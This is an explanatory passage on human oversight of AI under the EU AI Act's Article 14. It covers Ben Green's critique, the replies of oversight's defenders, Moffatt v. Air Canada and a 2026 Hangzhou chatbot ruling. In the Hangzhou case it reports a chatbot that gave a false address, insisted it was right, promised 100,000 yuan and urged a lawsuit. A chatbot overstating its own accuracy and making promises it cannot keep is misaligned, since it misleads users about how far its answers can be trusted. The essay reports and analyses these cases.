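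Proving a violation would be difficult, since a single decision rarely reveals a bias. Suppose a careful overseer accepts 20% of wrong outputs and a biased one accepts 60%. The biased overseer is then three times as likely to accept a single wrong output, but 81 times as likely (3⁴) to accept four out of four. An investigator therefore needs records of many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could examine evidence such as the time stamps on decisions.

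For some decisions, people disagree about which outputs are wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from Langer and colleagues in which the provider of a hiring tool says the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This is unfair by the provider's standard, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the employer may reasonably decide that the process was fair. The standard in EU discrimination law may also differ from the provider's. An overseer who approved the list might have deferred to the tool or used her own judgment.

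The Act also mentions only automation bias, which is relying too much on an AI, and not the opposite error of wrongly rejecting its outputs. A provider worried about fines for automation bias could design a system that encourages people to reject its outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk to keep humans in charge, but note that the extra errors would harm the deployer and the people affected. For example, if a benefits office wrongly rejects an AI's recommendation to pay someone, that person loses the money even if the official was alert to automation bias.

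### Ben Green's objection

Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that such rules can do harm as well as fail. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which appeared in a journal in 2022, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He found two flaws:

1. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that they can't, and training does little to change this.
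2. The promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. It gives a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, vendors and agencies can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

The second flaw could follow from the first. In an earlier example, the user of an assistant that was right 80% of the time caught 8 errors in every 100 answers but also rejected 8 right ones. If an official checked an algorithm's yes-or-no decisions in the same way, they would correct 8 errors and introduce 8 new ones, so 20 in every 100 decisions would still be wrong. The public would be no better off, but the agency could truthfully say that a human had reviewed every case.

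Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that overseers also lack time. He was discussing the people who review Gmail account bans, who "have many cases to review" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

He would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency before the system affects anyone, and the agency can meet that burden much more easily than an official with a queue of cases could.

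"Can't" is too strong a summary of the evidence on Green's first point. In most of the experiments, people rejected some wrong outputs, though far fewer than a safeguard should catch. Laboratory experiments don't test his second point, which is about how institutions behave. To test it, researchers would have to find out whether agencies buy worse algorithms when the law lets them rely on a human reviewer.

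### What defenders of oversight reply

Some reasons for human oversight don't depend on catching errors. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) lists dignity, legitimacy and accountability, and adds that people are more likely to trust an AI system when they know a human is involved. A refugee may reasonably want a person to decide her case even if that person makes as many mistakes as a machine. The argument from trust is weaker. The paper accepts that people often oversee algorithms badly, and if the human catches few errors, greater trust is the false sense of security that Green describes.

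Other defenders say that oversight works under the right conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls it one layer of safety within a larger system of risk management, because it can't deal with every risk. Oversight is effective only if errors are detectable, the overseer can spot them, and there is an intervention that works. On this view, Green's evidence shows that many overseers lack those conditions, which organisations could provide. That is a fair reply for a hospital or a benefits office, but it does little to help the woman with the syrup, since she can't see the error in the answer and nobody is responsible for making it easier to see.

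*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that Article 14 already requires more than the empty oversight Green criticises. It distinguishes a person "in the loop", who takes part in every decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in. An official who clicks "approve" on each case is in the loop, but she isn't overseeing the system unless her employer has prepared her to notice problems and act on them. Article 14 may therefore protect people better than the EU's older data protection rule, which restricts decisions made solely by machines and seems to require someone in the loop. But the paper concedes that it is hard to say how effective oversight must be.

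*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* takes the opposite view of the same wording. It argues that because Article 14 requires an ability to override the system, a regulator "can verify it no better than a client can". The paper cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help came from automation bias. That share is large, but it doesn't show how many errors the AI helped them avoid.

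Regulators could check how well human oversight works by having employers plant known errors among real cases and count how many their overseers catch. A precise estimate would require many planted errors. If an overseer caught 16 of 20, her true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. If she caught 80 of 100, the range would narrow to about 71% to 87%. The method works better for wrong doses and misread scans than for disputes about fairness, where people don't agree on what counts as an error.

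Tests like this would bring Article 14 close to the first half of Green's proposal, because somebody would have to produce evidence that the oversight works. The public still wouldn't get a vote on whether to use the system.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Private users can also turn to ordinary civil law after an error causes them a loss. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal considered whether a customer should have checked a chatbot's answer.

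Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of their ticket date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the same site, which said the policy didn't apply after travel. Moffatt flew to Toronto and back at full price and applied for the reduction within the 90 days, but didn't get it.

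To win, Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation. This meant showing that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly gave false or misleading information, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

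Air Canada also pointed out that the correct information was elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that the airline hadn't explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which was right, so relying on the chatbot was reasonable. The ruling didn't depend on how well Moffatt could read or use a website, so it would have protected customers equally whether or not they could easily have checked.

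The airline had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. This seems to be C$20 too little because of two C$10 errors. Moffatt calculated the fare difference as C$880.36. The tribunal changed this to C$870.36, but the two fares listed in the decision show that Moffatt was right, so even an adjudicator who checks the figures carefully can reject a correct one. The other error is in the reduced fare to Toronto.

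### How far the ruling reaches

The decision has little authority over other cases. Lerners LLP, a Canadian law firm, notes that the tribunal hears claims of up to C$5,000, and Business Law Today points out that the tribunal isn't a court. In an e-mail to other private-law scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. National Magazine predicted that a small claims court probably won't set the rules on AI and corporate liability. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* observes that it isn't clear whether the chatbot used AI.

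The facts also favoured Moffatt. The chatbot misstated Air Canada's own policy, which the airline knew and could easily have made the chatbot state correctly. A general chatbot that gives a wrong drug dose isn't describing its maker's policy, and a court might not find that the maker owed the user the same duty of care.

The ruling leaves open whether a company can use a disclaimer to shift the burden back to the user. Air Canada cited terms in its contract but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers rejected that defence for lack of evidence. Another company might argue that nobody can reasonably rely on a chatbot labelled "AI can make mistakes". If courts accepted this, knowing more about AI could leave a user worse off, because her reliance would look less reasonable. *Business Law Today* advises companies to warn consumers of an AI tool's limitations and to train it to be accurate.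 A warning is cheaper, but in Liao and Sundar's experiment a warning icon didn't reduce people's trust in false answers.

Winning also took skills that many people lack. Moffatt kept a screenshot, exchanged e-mails with the airline for months and argued the case without a lawyer. The decision came 15 months after the flights. Someone who struggles with forms might have given up at the first refusal. Moffatt found out about the error because Air Canada refused to pay, but a parent who gives a child too much paracetamol on a chatbot's advice may never learn that the advice was wrong.

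### A later ruling in China

In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a claim against the company behind a general chatbot, and neither side appealed. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reports that a user had asked the chatbot about university admissions in June 2025. The chatbot gave a false address for a campus, insisted that it was right and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It also suggested suing in that court. The user did so, seeking 9,999 yuan, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*.

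The court treated the chatbot's answers as a service instead of a product. Sixth Tone explains that users must therefore prove that the developer was at fault and that the error caused actual harm. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* adds that this user hadn't shown any harm, and that the chatbot had no authority to make binding promises. The judges feared that strict liability, under which a company pays even if it wasn't careless, would hold back innovation.

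Both claimants had to prove carelessness and a loss, so the two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Moffatt won damages for relying on false information, not because the chatbot's promise was binding. The important difference for users is how hard it is to prove fault. Anyone could see that Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the airline's website. Someone misled by a general-purpose chatbot may have to show what its developer should have done differently, which is hard for most people and harder for those with weak reading skills or little knowledge of AI.

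### Vulnerable consumers

The AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. Weak reading and numeracy aren't listed, though a court might count them as part of someone's social situation. Even then, a chatbot that gives everyone the same wrong dose isn't exploiting a vulnerability. The ban probably wouldn't cover a model that gave less educated users worse answers either, unless it exploited their lack of education to influence them.

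The Act also leaves the EU's consumer protection law in place. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, courts normally judge a business's conduct by its effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant and might be expected to click a link to an airline's refund policy. If a practice is likely to mislead only an identifiable group vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, and the business could have foreseen this, courts judge it by its effect on an average member of that group. This could help an older customer whom a shop's chatbot misled about a refund. It is less likely to help with a general chatbot's answer about a medicine, because the directive covers only practices connected with selling or supplying something to consumers.
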